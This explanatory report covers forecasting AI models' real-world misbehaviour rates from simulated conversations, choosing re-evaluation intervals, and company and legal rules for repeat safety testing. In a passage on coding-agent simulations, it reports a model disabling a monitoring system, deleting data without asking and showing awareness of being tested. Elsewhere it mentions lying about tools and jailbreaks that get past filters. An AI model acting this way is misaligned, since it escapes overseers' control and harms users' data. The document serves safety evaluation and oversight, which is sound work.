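A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the test environment differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, after its release. This gives three rates for the same model:

- the forecast, from the test environment and GPT-5.2's conversations
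- the rerun, from the test environment and GPT-5.4's conversations
- the real rate, from the real service and GPT-5.4's conversations

The forecast and the rerun differ only in their inputs, and the rerun and the real rate differ only in the environment. The total error is the product of the two:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / real rate)

The first ratio measures the error from using old inputs, which was at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low, so if the inputs account for at most a factor of 2.5, the environment accounts for at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the test responses with different software from the real service, a mismatch they have since corrected. The two errors can also cancel out,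 so both could be large even when the forecast is accurate.

The 2.5-fold figure applies to test inputs between about 6 and 15 weeks old, since the GPT-5.2 conversations dated from December 11 to January 31 and the GPT-5.4 conversations from March 12 to 26. It includes endogenous and exogenous drift, as well as some sampling noise, because the rarer misbehaviours appeared only a few times in each sample. It is the largest of 20 errors in one upgrade, and another upgrade could easily produce a larger one. Still, a developer can use it as a rough margin. If the harm rate must stay below 20 per 100,000 for the next two or three months, the developer would want a forecast of 8 or less, even with a perfect test environment.

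A developer can look for environment errors before the release by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rate with the real one. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0, so the simulation was about a third too low. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5. Scaling it up by the same proportion gives 54, which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But across the nine kinds of forbidden content with published figures for both models, this correction would have reduced the average error only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold. The comparison is more useful as a warning, because a large mismatch for the current model is a reason not to trust the forecast for the next one.

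### Why the newest conversations are usually best

A developer building the test has to choose how far back to collect conversations. Conversations from several months cover more subjects and seasons, while those from the last week or two are closer to what the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues used the longer period for their forecasts and later concluded that the shorter one might have been better.

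They changed their minds after finding that the median variation between weeks of one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

If changing inputs caused the weekly variation, a sample from two months ago could be as misleading as one from before the last upgrade. The evidence that inputs were the cause is weak, though, because OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those weeks. Some of the variation is probably chance. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 50,000 conversations a week, so a misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about five times a week, and chance alone could easily produce three cases one week and seven the next.

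A cleaner test would have one model, with one system prompt, answer conversations from each of the past ten weeks. Any difference in harm rate between weeks, beyond chance, would then come from the conversations. (They would still contain replies that the old model wrote under earlier system prompts, but those are part of the new model's input.) If the harm rate is about the same every week, the developer can use the whole period and get a larger sample. If it has been rising, only the latest weeks are representative of current conversations.

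In the running example, the harm rate is 5 per 100,000 plus another 5 for each percentage point of sensitive requests. Suppose that share had risen steadily from 1% to 2% over the predecessor's last two months. A test on conversations from the whole period would include 1.5% sensitive requests on average and give a harm rate of 12.5 per 100,000. A test of the same model on only the latest conversations would give 15. The longer sample would be out of date on the day of the release, before anyone had reacted to the new model.

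A large service rarely needs to go back far to find enough conversations. The GPT-5.4 sample had 700,000 from two weeks. The main drawback of using only recent conversations is that usage varies by season. For example, a test built in late December includes too little homework. A developer can compensate by adding a separate sample of conversations from the same weeks a year earlier.

### What old conversations leave out

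A simulation cannot include users' replies to the new model's answers, or the questions they start asking once they know what it does well.

The check after release came too early to show much of this adaptation. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real rates between 7 and 21 days after its release. In the running example, where the inputs close 30% of the remaining gap each week, the harm rate over those two weeks would average about 15 per 100,000, halfway between the 10 at release and the eventual 20. The forecast would appear to be off by a factor of 1.5, the same as the median error in the study, and the developer might reasonably be satisfied with it, even though the error would eventually reach a factor of 2. Repeating the check after two or three months takes little work, since the grader already exists.

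New tools are harder to test this way. If the old model could not make purchases, users did not ask it to, so old conversations will not show how the new model handles a payment. A developer adding a tool could write test tasks for it by hand, or release it to a small group first and build the next simulation from that group's conversations. Longer tasks raise the same difficulty. OpenAI writes in its account of safeguards for long-running models that an evaluation should match real use in the length of tasks as well as the mix.

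Even familiar tools are difficult to simulate. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They showed a judge model the real and simulated endings of each task and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

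OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra took 34 actions that a monitor rated as seriously misaligned, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation was less convincing this time, with the judge choosing the simulated version in 42.6% of cases. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness changed the comparison little. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because customers' tasks differ from theirs.

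### How many conversations a rare failure requires

A simulation can reveal only failures that occur in its sample. If a failure occurs in a share p of responses, the chance that a test of n conversations contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is about 95% when n = 3/p. Suppose the chat model in the running example has a dangerous failure that occurs once in a million responses. With ten million responses a month, it will happen about ten times a month. A test of 200,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of containing a single case, and the developer would need 3 million conversations to have a 95% chance.

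One case may not be enough either, because an audit can easily miss a single strange response. When Williams and colleagues searched for new kinds of misalignment, they assumed that the audit would detect only kinds that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. By this stricter standard, their 700,000 conversations could rule out new kinds with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000, or 20 expected cases. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure the same way would take about 20 million conversations.

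Developers can reduce these numbers by choosing conversations where trouble is more likely and then correcting the estimate for that choice. If the one-in-a-million failure occurred only in the 1% of conversations on sensitive subjects, its rate among them would be 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 sensitive conversations would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI has developed a sampling method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. Developers need to know which conversations are riskier, because a sample of sensitive subjects will miss a failure that occurs only in conversations about cooking, however large the sample is. Old conversations also can't contain a failure that needs a jailbreak nobody has invented yet, so developers still need testers who attack the model.

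### What outsiders can do without private logs

Academics, auditors and customers cannot sample a developer's conversations, but they can run the same procedure on public ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each respond to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the resulting rates with the models' real rates in ChatGPT. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

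This is a surprisingly small penalty for inputs that were about two years old and came from a different group of users. It suggests that in ordinary chat, many harm rates depend only moderately on the exact mix of conversations. But some forecasts were much worse than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six misbehaviours most closely tied to tool use, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat has few conversations that involve tool use. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

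Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's hidden reasoning, which can show whether the model had identified a statement as false. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error for misalignment from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for one misbehaviour, concealing uncertainty.

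Evaluators can also use public conversations to compare models from different developers, since every model answers the same inputs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 decide which responses were misaligned. Their ranking was almost identical to the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, for the 11 models that had both scores. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so an outside group would do better to use graders from several companies. Small differences between models also deserve caution. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5 models would have the lower real rate of a given misbehaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random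 guessing.

Outsiders can estimate a model's actual harm rate by using the real rates that OpenAI has published as a reference. Suppose an auditor runs GPT-5.4 on WildChat and finds hate in 20 responses per 100,000. The published real rate is 39.0 per 100,000, so the public conversations understate it by about half. If a newer model produces 10 per 100,000 on the same conversations with the same grader, the auditor's best guess for its real rate is about 20. This assumes that the ratio of the WildChat rate to the real rate is the same for both models, and that the auditor's grader applies OpenAI's definition of hate. It also ignores ChatGPT's system prompt and safety filters, which a model accessed through the API may lack. The estimate will become less accurate as people's use of chat models changes from what it was in 2024, unless someone collects newer conversations from users who agree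 to share them.

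## Calculating how often to repeat an evaluation

A test built from recent conversations starts to go out of date as soon as the developer releases the model. Repeating it on fresh conversations takes money and staff time, but the risk of acting on an outdated result grows with each week without a new test. The best re-evaluation interval, the time between two runs of the same evaluation on fresh inputs, minimizes the sum of the testing expense and the expected loss from acting on outdated results. The calculation depends on whether the harm rate drifts gradually or changes suddenly, for example after a new jailbreak.

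### The interval for gradual drift

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, treat the reliability of a deployed system as a number that moves by a small, unpredictable amount every week. Applied to a harm rate, their calculation uses four quantities:

- h, the re-evaluation interval in weeks
- c, the cost of one test
- q, the variance of the harm rate's movement in one week
- κ (kappa), the loss weight, which is the weekly cost of being wrong about the harm rate by one unit

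The loss grows with the square of the error, so an error of two units costs 4κ a week. The variances of independent weekly movements add up, so the expected squared error s weeks after a test is qs, and the expected loss is κqs a week. Over a whole interval, s averages h/2. Testing costs c/h a week, which gives

weekly cost = c/h + κqh/2

Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two effects cancel, at c/h² = κq/2, so the best interval is

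h = √(2c/(κq))

Suppose testing the chat model in the running example costs $20,000 and the model's harm rate typically moves by 2 per 100,000 in a week, so q is 4. If κ is $100, an error of 10 per 100,000 costs $10,000 a week, either in harm the developer could have prevented or in precautions it didn't need. Since κq is 400, the best interval is √(40,000/400), or 10 weeks.

| Weeks between tests | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
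|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of tests per week | $8,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Cost of errors per week | $500 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $8,500 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $8,500 |

The formula holds only if the drift has a steady speed and no overall direction. Neither condition is met just after a release, when users are still adapting and a frozen model needs more frequent tests. If the harm rate rises steadily by m a week and the developer doesn't correct for the rise, the squared error after s weeks is m²s², and the best interval becomes the cube root of 3c/(2κm²). For a rise of 1 per 100,000 a week, the best interval is 6.7 weeks.

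The test's own sampling error must also be small compared with the drift between tests. A test of 200,000 conversations at a harm rate of 10 per 100,000 finds about 20 harmful responses, so its sampling variance R is about 5. Zhang and Esposito's full formula adds κP₀ to the weekly cost, where P₀ is the variance that remains just after a test:

P₀ = (√((qh)² + 4qhR) − qh)/2

This shortens the best interval from 10 weeks to only 9.9. If the same $20,000 paid for just 20,000 conversations, R would be 50. The best interval would then be about 8 weeks, because the developer would need to combine more tests to get a usable estimate.

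Finally, Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no value if its result cannot change what the firm does. In the deployment they studied, new results arrived about every fortnight, but the firm updated its system only three times in five months. A developer that can change its model or safety filter only once a quarter gains little from weekly tests, unless it can respond faster in another way, such as switching off a feature.

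### A measured drift rate

Zhang and Esposito estimated q for Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. Their checklist covered nine aspects of quality, including delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. The researchers combined these into one index, adjusted it for how strict each reviewer was, and measured its changes in standard deviations of the individual scores.

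Outside the three updates in the firm's records, the index moved by 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week. The researchers then calculated how long the firm could go without a test before its uncertainty reached 0.20, the largest change they had seen around an update. Since the variance grows by 0.086² a week, the answer is roughly

0.20²/0.086² = 0.0400/0.0074 = 5.4 weeks

The exact calculation first subtracts the variance left after the last batch. The published forecasts imply a remaining variance of about 0.003, which gives a horizon of 5.0 weeks. By then, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had happened. This horizon is not the same as the best interval, because it ignores what tests and errors cost.

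The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 14 batches. The 95% interval for the weekly movement runs from 0.041 to 0.180, which puts the horizon between 1 and 21 weeks.

The index also moved in three steps instead of drifting steadily: one with the April update, one in late May with no recorded update, and one around the late July updates. When Zhang and Esposito accounted for the May step as well as the updates, their estimate of the remaining drift fell to zero. The five-week figure is therefore a rough guide to how soon a firm relying on its own records might be badly wrong, not a forecast of gradual decay.

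We can't attribute the May step to users alone. The firm may have changed a setting without recording it, or the supplier of the underlying model may have updated it under the same name. The share of interviews for software jobs also rose, from 17% in March to 27% in May. The 0.086 therefore reflects more than changes in the inputs. This matters less for setting a schedule, because an old result is misleading whatever the cause.

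The rate of critical failures, such as lost data or dropped calls, is closer to a harm rate than the quality index is. It moved more gradually, by 0.76 percentage points in a typical week. After 12 weeks without a test, the forecast would have a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The rate ranged only from about 2.5% to 6.3% over the whole study, so the firm would not know whether the current rate was near the top or bottom of that range.

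A developer knows when it updates its own system and can test after each update. Its regularly scheduled tests then only have to cover changes that it can't explain from its records. Those changes would probably be smaller for a developer that records every settings change and uses a fixed version of its supplier's model.

Zhang and Esposito did not calculate a best interval, because they knew neither the full cost of a batch nor the cost of errors. But a developer can use the formula in reverse to check whether its schedule makes sense. The firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 every two weeks. If that were the whole cost of a batch, testing every two weeks would be best only if κq were 2 × 3,600/2², or $1,800. An error of 0.20 standard deviations would have to cost about $9,700 a week. If the firm thinks such an error costs much less, it is testing too often.

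### The interval for sudden changes

A new attack can cause harm from the day somebody finds it until the developer notices. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of new attacks per week, and L the weekly loss from each one until a test reveals it and the developer stops it. An interval of h weeks contains λh attacks on average. Each is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, so it lasts an average of h/2 weeks and costs Lh/2. The weekly cost is

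c/h + λLh/2

and the best interval is

h = √(2c/(λL))

If a new attack appears every ten weeks on average, λ is 0.1 per week. If each attack costs $40,000 a week while undetected and a test again costs $20,000, the best interval is √(40,000/4,000), or about 3.2 weeks. Tests and undetected attacks then each cost about $6,300 a week.

The formula is exact if every attack adds its own loss. If one undetected attack already does all the damage that attackers could do, a second one before the next test adds nothing, and the formula is accurate only when λh is small. Leung (2005), in *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, gives the exact condition for a similar problem, a machine that stops earning when it breaks but whose owner finds out only at the next inspection. Without a repair cost, and with x standing for λh, it is

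(1 + x)e^(−x) = 1 − λc/L

In the example, the right side is 0.95 and x is 0.355, so the best interval is 3.6 weeks instead of 3.2. Testing every 3.2 weeks would cost less than 1% more.

The square-root formula can be badly wrong when inspections are very expensive. In one of Leung's examples, a machine fails about once every 100 days and an inspection costs as much as the machine earns in 90 days. The best interval is 468 days. The formula gives 138 days, and inspecting that often would lose money.

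A test can also miss an attack that is already under way. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, work out the correction when each inspection independently misses a failure with probability b:

h = √(2c(1 − b)/(λL(1 + b)))

If a test misses half of all new attacks, the best interval falls from 3.2 weeks to 1.8. But if the evaluators only rerun stored attack prompts, b is 1 for a truly new attack, and testing at any frequency won't help. Piet and colleagues describe a monitoring method that could reduce misses. It separates the reusable part of a suspected jailbreak from the harmful request that came with it, then tests whether that part gets a model to produce harmful output.

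Kaio and Osaki also allow the failure rate to change over time by using the current rate in the formula. In their worked example, this costs only about 0.5% more than the exact schedule. If new attacks were four times as common in the month after a release, the developer would test every 1.6 weeks during that month.

The arrival rate can be much higher than 0.1. The 15 new threats to Sangfor's filter arrived at roughly 1.7 a week. If each one cost $40,000 a week, the best interval between evaluations would be about five days.

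The delay between running a test and acting on its result also matters. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers typically submitted a score about a week after the interview. Each week of delay lets every attack run a week longer, which adds λL, or $4,000 a week in the example, no matter how often the developer tests. If attackers copy a working method within days, a developer may gain more from responding faster than from testing more often.

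In the two examples, the developer would sample ordinary conversations every ten weeks and run a separate test for new attacks every three.

### When the inputs are wrong

Developers can often state the cost of a test fairly precisely, but they may have to guess the other inputs. Because both formulas take a square root, an input that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two.

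| True inputs, compared with those assumed | Best interval, gradual drift | Best interval, sudden changes | Extra cost of keeping the original interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 0% |
| κq or λL four times as high | 5 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 25% |
| κq or λL a quarter as high | 20 weeks | 6.3 weeks | 25% |
| Test cost four times as high | 20 weeks | 6.3 weeks | 25% |
| Test cost four times as high and κq or λL a quarter as high | 40 weeks | 12.6 weeks | 113% |

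An evaluation interval that is too long or too short by a factor of r multiplies the lowest possible cost by (r + 1/r)/2, so even a rough estimate of the drift can produce a reasonable schedule. The 95% interval for Zara's weekly movement extends by a factor of about 2.1 on either side of 0.086. If the true figure lay anywhere in that range, a schedule based on 0.086 would cost at most about 29% more than the best one.

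A developer needs to know whether its estimate is a variance or a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is wrong by a factor of four, the variance q is wrong by a factor of 16 and the interval by a factor of four.

Underestimating the drift also costs more in dollars than overestimating it. A developer that tests every 10 weeks overpays by $2,000 a week if κq is really 1,600, but by only $500 a week if it is really 100. If the two values are equally likely, the developer minimizes its expected cost by using their average, 850, in the formula, which gives an interval of about 7 weeks.

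### Fixed schedules and alarms

*Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) points out that a fixed schedule can lead to unnecessary measurements when little has changed. A developer could instead test only after an alarm, such as a jump in the share of sensitive requests.

In theory, better timing could cut the total cost substantially. Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over a Channel with Random Delay*, study how to track a quantity that moves at random, as the harm rate does in the formula for gradual drift. They compare measuring it at fixed intervals with measuring it whenever it has moved by a set amount since the last measurement. For the same average number of measurements, and with little delay, the second method has one third of the mean squared error. In the first example, this would reduce the cost of errors from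 κqh/2 to κqh/6. The developer would test every 17 weeks on average, and the total cost would fall from $4,000 a week to about $2,300.

But this method requires observing the quantity continuously, and a developer who could do that for the true harm rate wouldn't need the test. In practice, alarms depend on something easier to observe, so they may go off falsely or miss real changes in the harm rate.

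Researchers have compared schedules and alarms mostly for retraining, where the developer similarly pays to replace something that has gone out of date. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations with a simple classifier and a limited number of retrainings. A fixed schedule spread them evenly. An error alarm retrained the classifier when its recent error rate crossed a limit, and a drift detector did so when the error rate had changed by a statistically significant amount. On artificial data, the classifier's accuracy after the change was:

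| Type of change | Fixed schedule | Error alarm | Drift detector | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The error alarm used at least about two thirds of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the data had changed. The drift detector often missed gradual change and then used only 30% of its retrainings, so part of the fixed schedule's lead comes from retraining more often. Alarms did better than the fixed schedule only when the data kept switching between two states, and that difference could be due to chance.

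Dasari's alarms also had an advantage that safety evaluators lack, because the simulation revealed the correct answer right after each prediction. For a chat model, a grader first has to find the harmful responses, which are rare. When the classifier also learned from every new example, the choice between schedules and alarms made no practical difference. A model that keeps learning this way may need more safety tests, even though it needs fewer full retrainings.

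How long a task takes limits how often it can be repeated. When retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, the system had to skip every second retraining. Similarly, evaluators who need three weeks to complete a test can't repeat it every two weeks without running tests in parallel.

Alarms worked better than a fixed schedule in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026), which used 1.35 million loans to predict which borrowers would default in each year from 2010 to 2018. Retraining every year scored 45 on the paper's cost scale. A policy that acted only when both the data and the model's performance raised alarms scored 12, about 73% lower.

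Rahman and Tabassum measured accuracy as the chance that the model scores a borrower who defaults as riskier than one who repays. Accuracy was 0.661 with yearly retraining, 0.641 with the alarm and 0.608 with no updates. Using the alarm instead of yearly retraining therefore lost 0.020, which is 38% of what yearly retraining gained over no updates. They chose the alarm's thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it, which probably makes the result look too good. They did not try a fixed schedule with fewer updates, such as retraining every four years, so the saving may come from updating less often rather than from updating at the right time.

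*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli and Ji, 2026) made that comparison for a model that predicts flight delays. A system that learned when to update the model used 88% less computing time on updates than a frequent fixed schedule. It used only 31% less than a fixed schedule that updated about as often, and that saving is hard to interpret because both ran the same update routine. The model was also barely better than guessing under every policy, so the study is weak evidence that good timing improves predictions.

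Smaller updates can also lower costs. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system for models that many devices train together. The system usually retrains only the group of devices whose data have changed, and it cut total retraining costs by up to 83% with similar or better accuracy.

An alarm's sensitivity should depend on the cost of responding to it. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) found that standard drift detectors retrain too often when retraining is expensive, because they test only whether the data have changed. The paper's method forecasts how much accuracy the model will lose and compares that loss with the cost of retraining. It had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets and came a close second on the other. On electricity price data, it retrained an average of 2.5 times when retraining was cheap and 0.1 times when it was expensive,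 while a standard detector retrained once in both cases.

For safety evaluations, these results favour a fixed schedule with alarms that can bring the next test forward, a combination that Dasari suggests for future research. In the example of sudden changes, suppose an alarm immediately catches three quarters of new attacks. Scheduled tests then have to find only the other quarter, so the best interval between them doubles to 6.3 weeks. Scheduled tests and undetected attacks together cost about $6,300 a week, and tests after genuine alarms add $1,500. The total of $7,800 a week is $4,800 less than the $12,600 without an alarm. Since each false alarm costs $20,000, the alarm saves money if false alarms happen less than about once every four weeks.

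### Harm that no schedule can prevent

Both formulas assume that finding a problem early through testing can prevent most of the loss. Some harm is severe, happens all at once and can't be undone, as when a model gives someone a workable plan for a biological weapon. A test the following week would show that the model can be made to do this, but the attacker would already have the plan.

Suppose an attacker needs one day to use a new method. If the developer tests once a week, a test will fall within that day only one time in seven. If such attacks occur once in ten years on average, weekly tests would reduce successful ones only to about once in twelve years, even if every test were perfect and the developer responded immediately. The formula treats an attack that lasts a day as one seventh as harmful as one that lasts a week, so entering an enormous loss would produce a very short but misleading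 interval.

If the danger grows gradually, a safety margin can make up for the time between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that sets "alert thresholds" in its tests of dangerous capabilities to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. The developer says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up. The review gives the developer 10% for evaluation frequency because the developer doesn't explain how large its safety buffer is or how it decides when to test.

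The margin between the alert threshold and the level the developer considers dangerous has to cover the time until the next test and the time needed to respond. Suppose that, as attack methods improve, testers' success rate on a dangerous task rises by at most 2 percentage points a month. If tests are three months apart and new safeguards take another two months, the threshold must be at least 10 points below that level, and lower still to allow for errors in the test.

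No practical margin covers a jailbreak that raises the success rate from almost zero to 90% in a day. Protection against such a jailbreak has to work on each request, without relying on a recent test result. For example, the developer can check each response before the user sees it, require a person to approve any irreversible action, or give dangerous capabilities only to users whose identity it has verified. Regular tests are still useful for checking whether these safeguards work. The safeguards also need to be independent enough that one new method doesn't defeat them all. If the developer can't make them that independent, it should withhold the capability, even if the model recently passed its tests.

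## What developers and regulators require after release

In the earlier calculations, the best time to repeat an evaluation depended on how fast the harm rate drifts and how often new attacks appear. Developers and regulators rarely use either quantity. Most of their rules require a new evaluation when the model changes, usually because it has become more capable. Some also require reports at fixed intervals or after an incident.

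### Company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports.

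Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so if an internal model is found to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

The policy sets a schedule for Risk Reports. Each report must give evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun the evaluations or collect fresh inputs for them. A model released in the spring could appear in two successive reports with the same spring results.

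The reports also describe models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report, for example, covers models as of July 15. If Anthropic takes the full six months to publish the next one, readers in February 2027 will be relying on an assessment that is seven months old.

Anthropic used to require comprehensive assessments on a schedule. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval from three months to six, after finding that the three-month rule made teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. The last evaluations under the old rule finished three days late because teams were improving their methods, according to Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

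The 2024 rule required a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training. It also required one after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. An unchanged model would never have met either condition, however long people used it.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, both during development and at each "covered deployment". Covered deployments include the release of a new frontier model and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing one, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The framework sets no fixed interval for repeating the tests. To keep up with frequent releases, OpenAI uses evaluations that it can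 run quickly, and periodically does deeper studies to check that these evaluations still work.

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

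Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

Such rules let a developer build on earlier work when a new model is no more capable than an old one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compared the model with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic used the comparison as a starting point and still tested Opus 5 before release.

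### Laws, the EU code and official guidance

Company frameworks came before the laws, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Much of the laws' focus on new models comes from those frameworks.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess a model before putting it on the market and to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds.

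Under the code, such grounds include material changes in the model's capabilities or in how people use it. They also include serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one, and new developments that mean the original evaluations no longer reflect real conditions.

For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed since the last update. The code requires signatories to monitor their models after release, which can include collecting user feedback, paying people to report weaknesses and giving outside evaluators access.

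California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

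These larger developers also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. The act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

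The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, recommends monitoring AI systems in use and evaluating them regularly for safety risks. Each organisation decides how often to do these evaluations. The framework also warns that AI systems may need maintenance more often than ordinary software because of drift.

| Document | Who must act | What prompts a new assessment or report | Fixed interval | What becomes public |
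|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Risk Report, with redactions |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | OpenAI | A new frontier model, or a significant change in how OpenAI offers an old one | None | Test results and reasoning for major releases |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Google DeepMind | First release, then meaningful capability gains | None for an unchanged model | Model cards, in practice |
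| EU code, July 2025 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Material changes in capability or use, serious incidents, outdated evaluations | 6 months for the most capable models, unless unchanged | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models | A new or substantially modified model, or a critical incident | Yearly framework review; internal-use summary every 3 months by default | Framework and transparency reports |
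| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from 2027 | Similar to California's | Yearly framework review | Safety framework |
| NIST's framework, 2023 | Anyone, voluntarily | Each organisation chooses | None | Nothing required |

A single developer can have obligations from several rows of the table. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risk assessment, model reporting and the handling of critical safety incidents. When OpenAI announced the framework in May, it said the document explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

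### Which triggers respond to changing users and attackers

In the running example, the harm rate doubles because users ask about sensitive subjects more often. The model has not changed, so no capability trigger applies. The extra 1,000 harmful responses a month are spread over many conversations and may include none that anyone would report as an incident.

Most of these documents wouldn't cover the extra harm anyway, because they concern much larger disasters. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. SB 53 sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Bad advice about medicines could harm many people one at a time without reaching either threshold. A developer would need its own rule for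 when to test again for this kind of harm.

These requirements can cover a change in what attackers do. Suppose a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and attackers begin sharing a method that gets 40% of them through. The EU code covers this case most directly, since the method undermines the evaluations behind the Model Report. The same would be true if a large new group of users brought a systemic risk that the provider hadn't considered.

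However, the duty to update begins only if the provider has grounds to believe that something has changed, which it may not have if its monitoring misses the new method. The six-month update could have caught the problem, but unchanged models are exempt from it. The code therefore depends heavily on the quality of the provider's monitoring.

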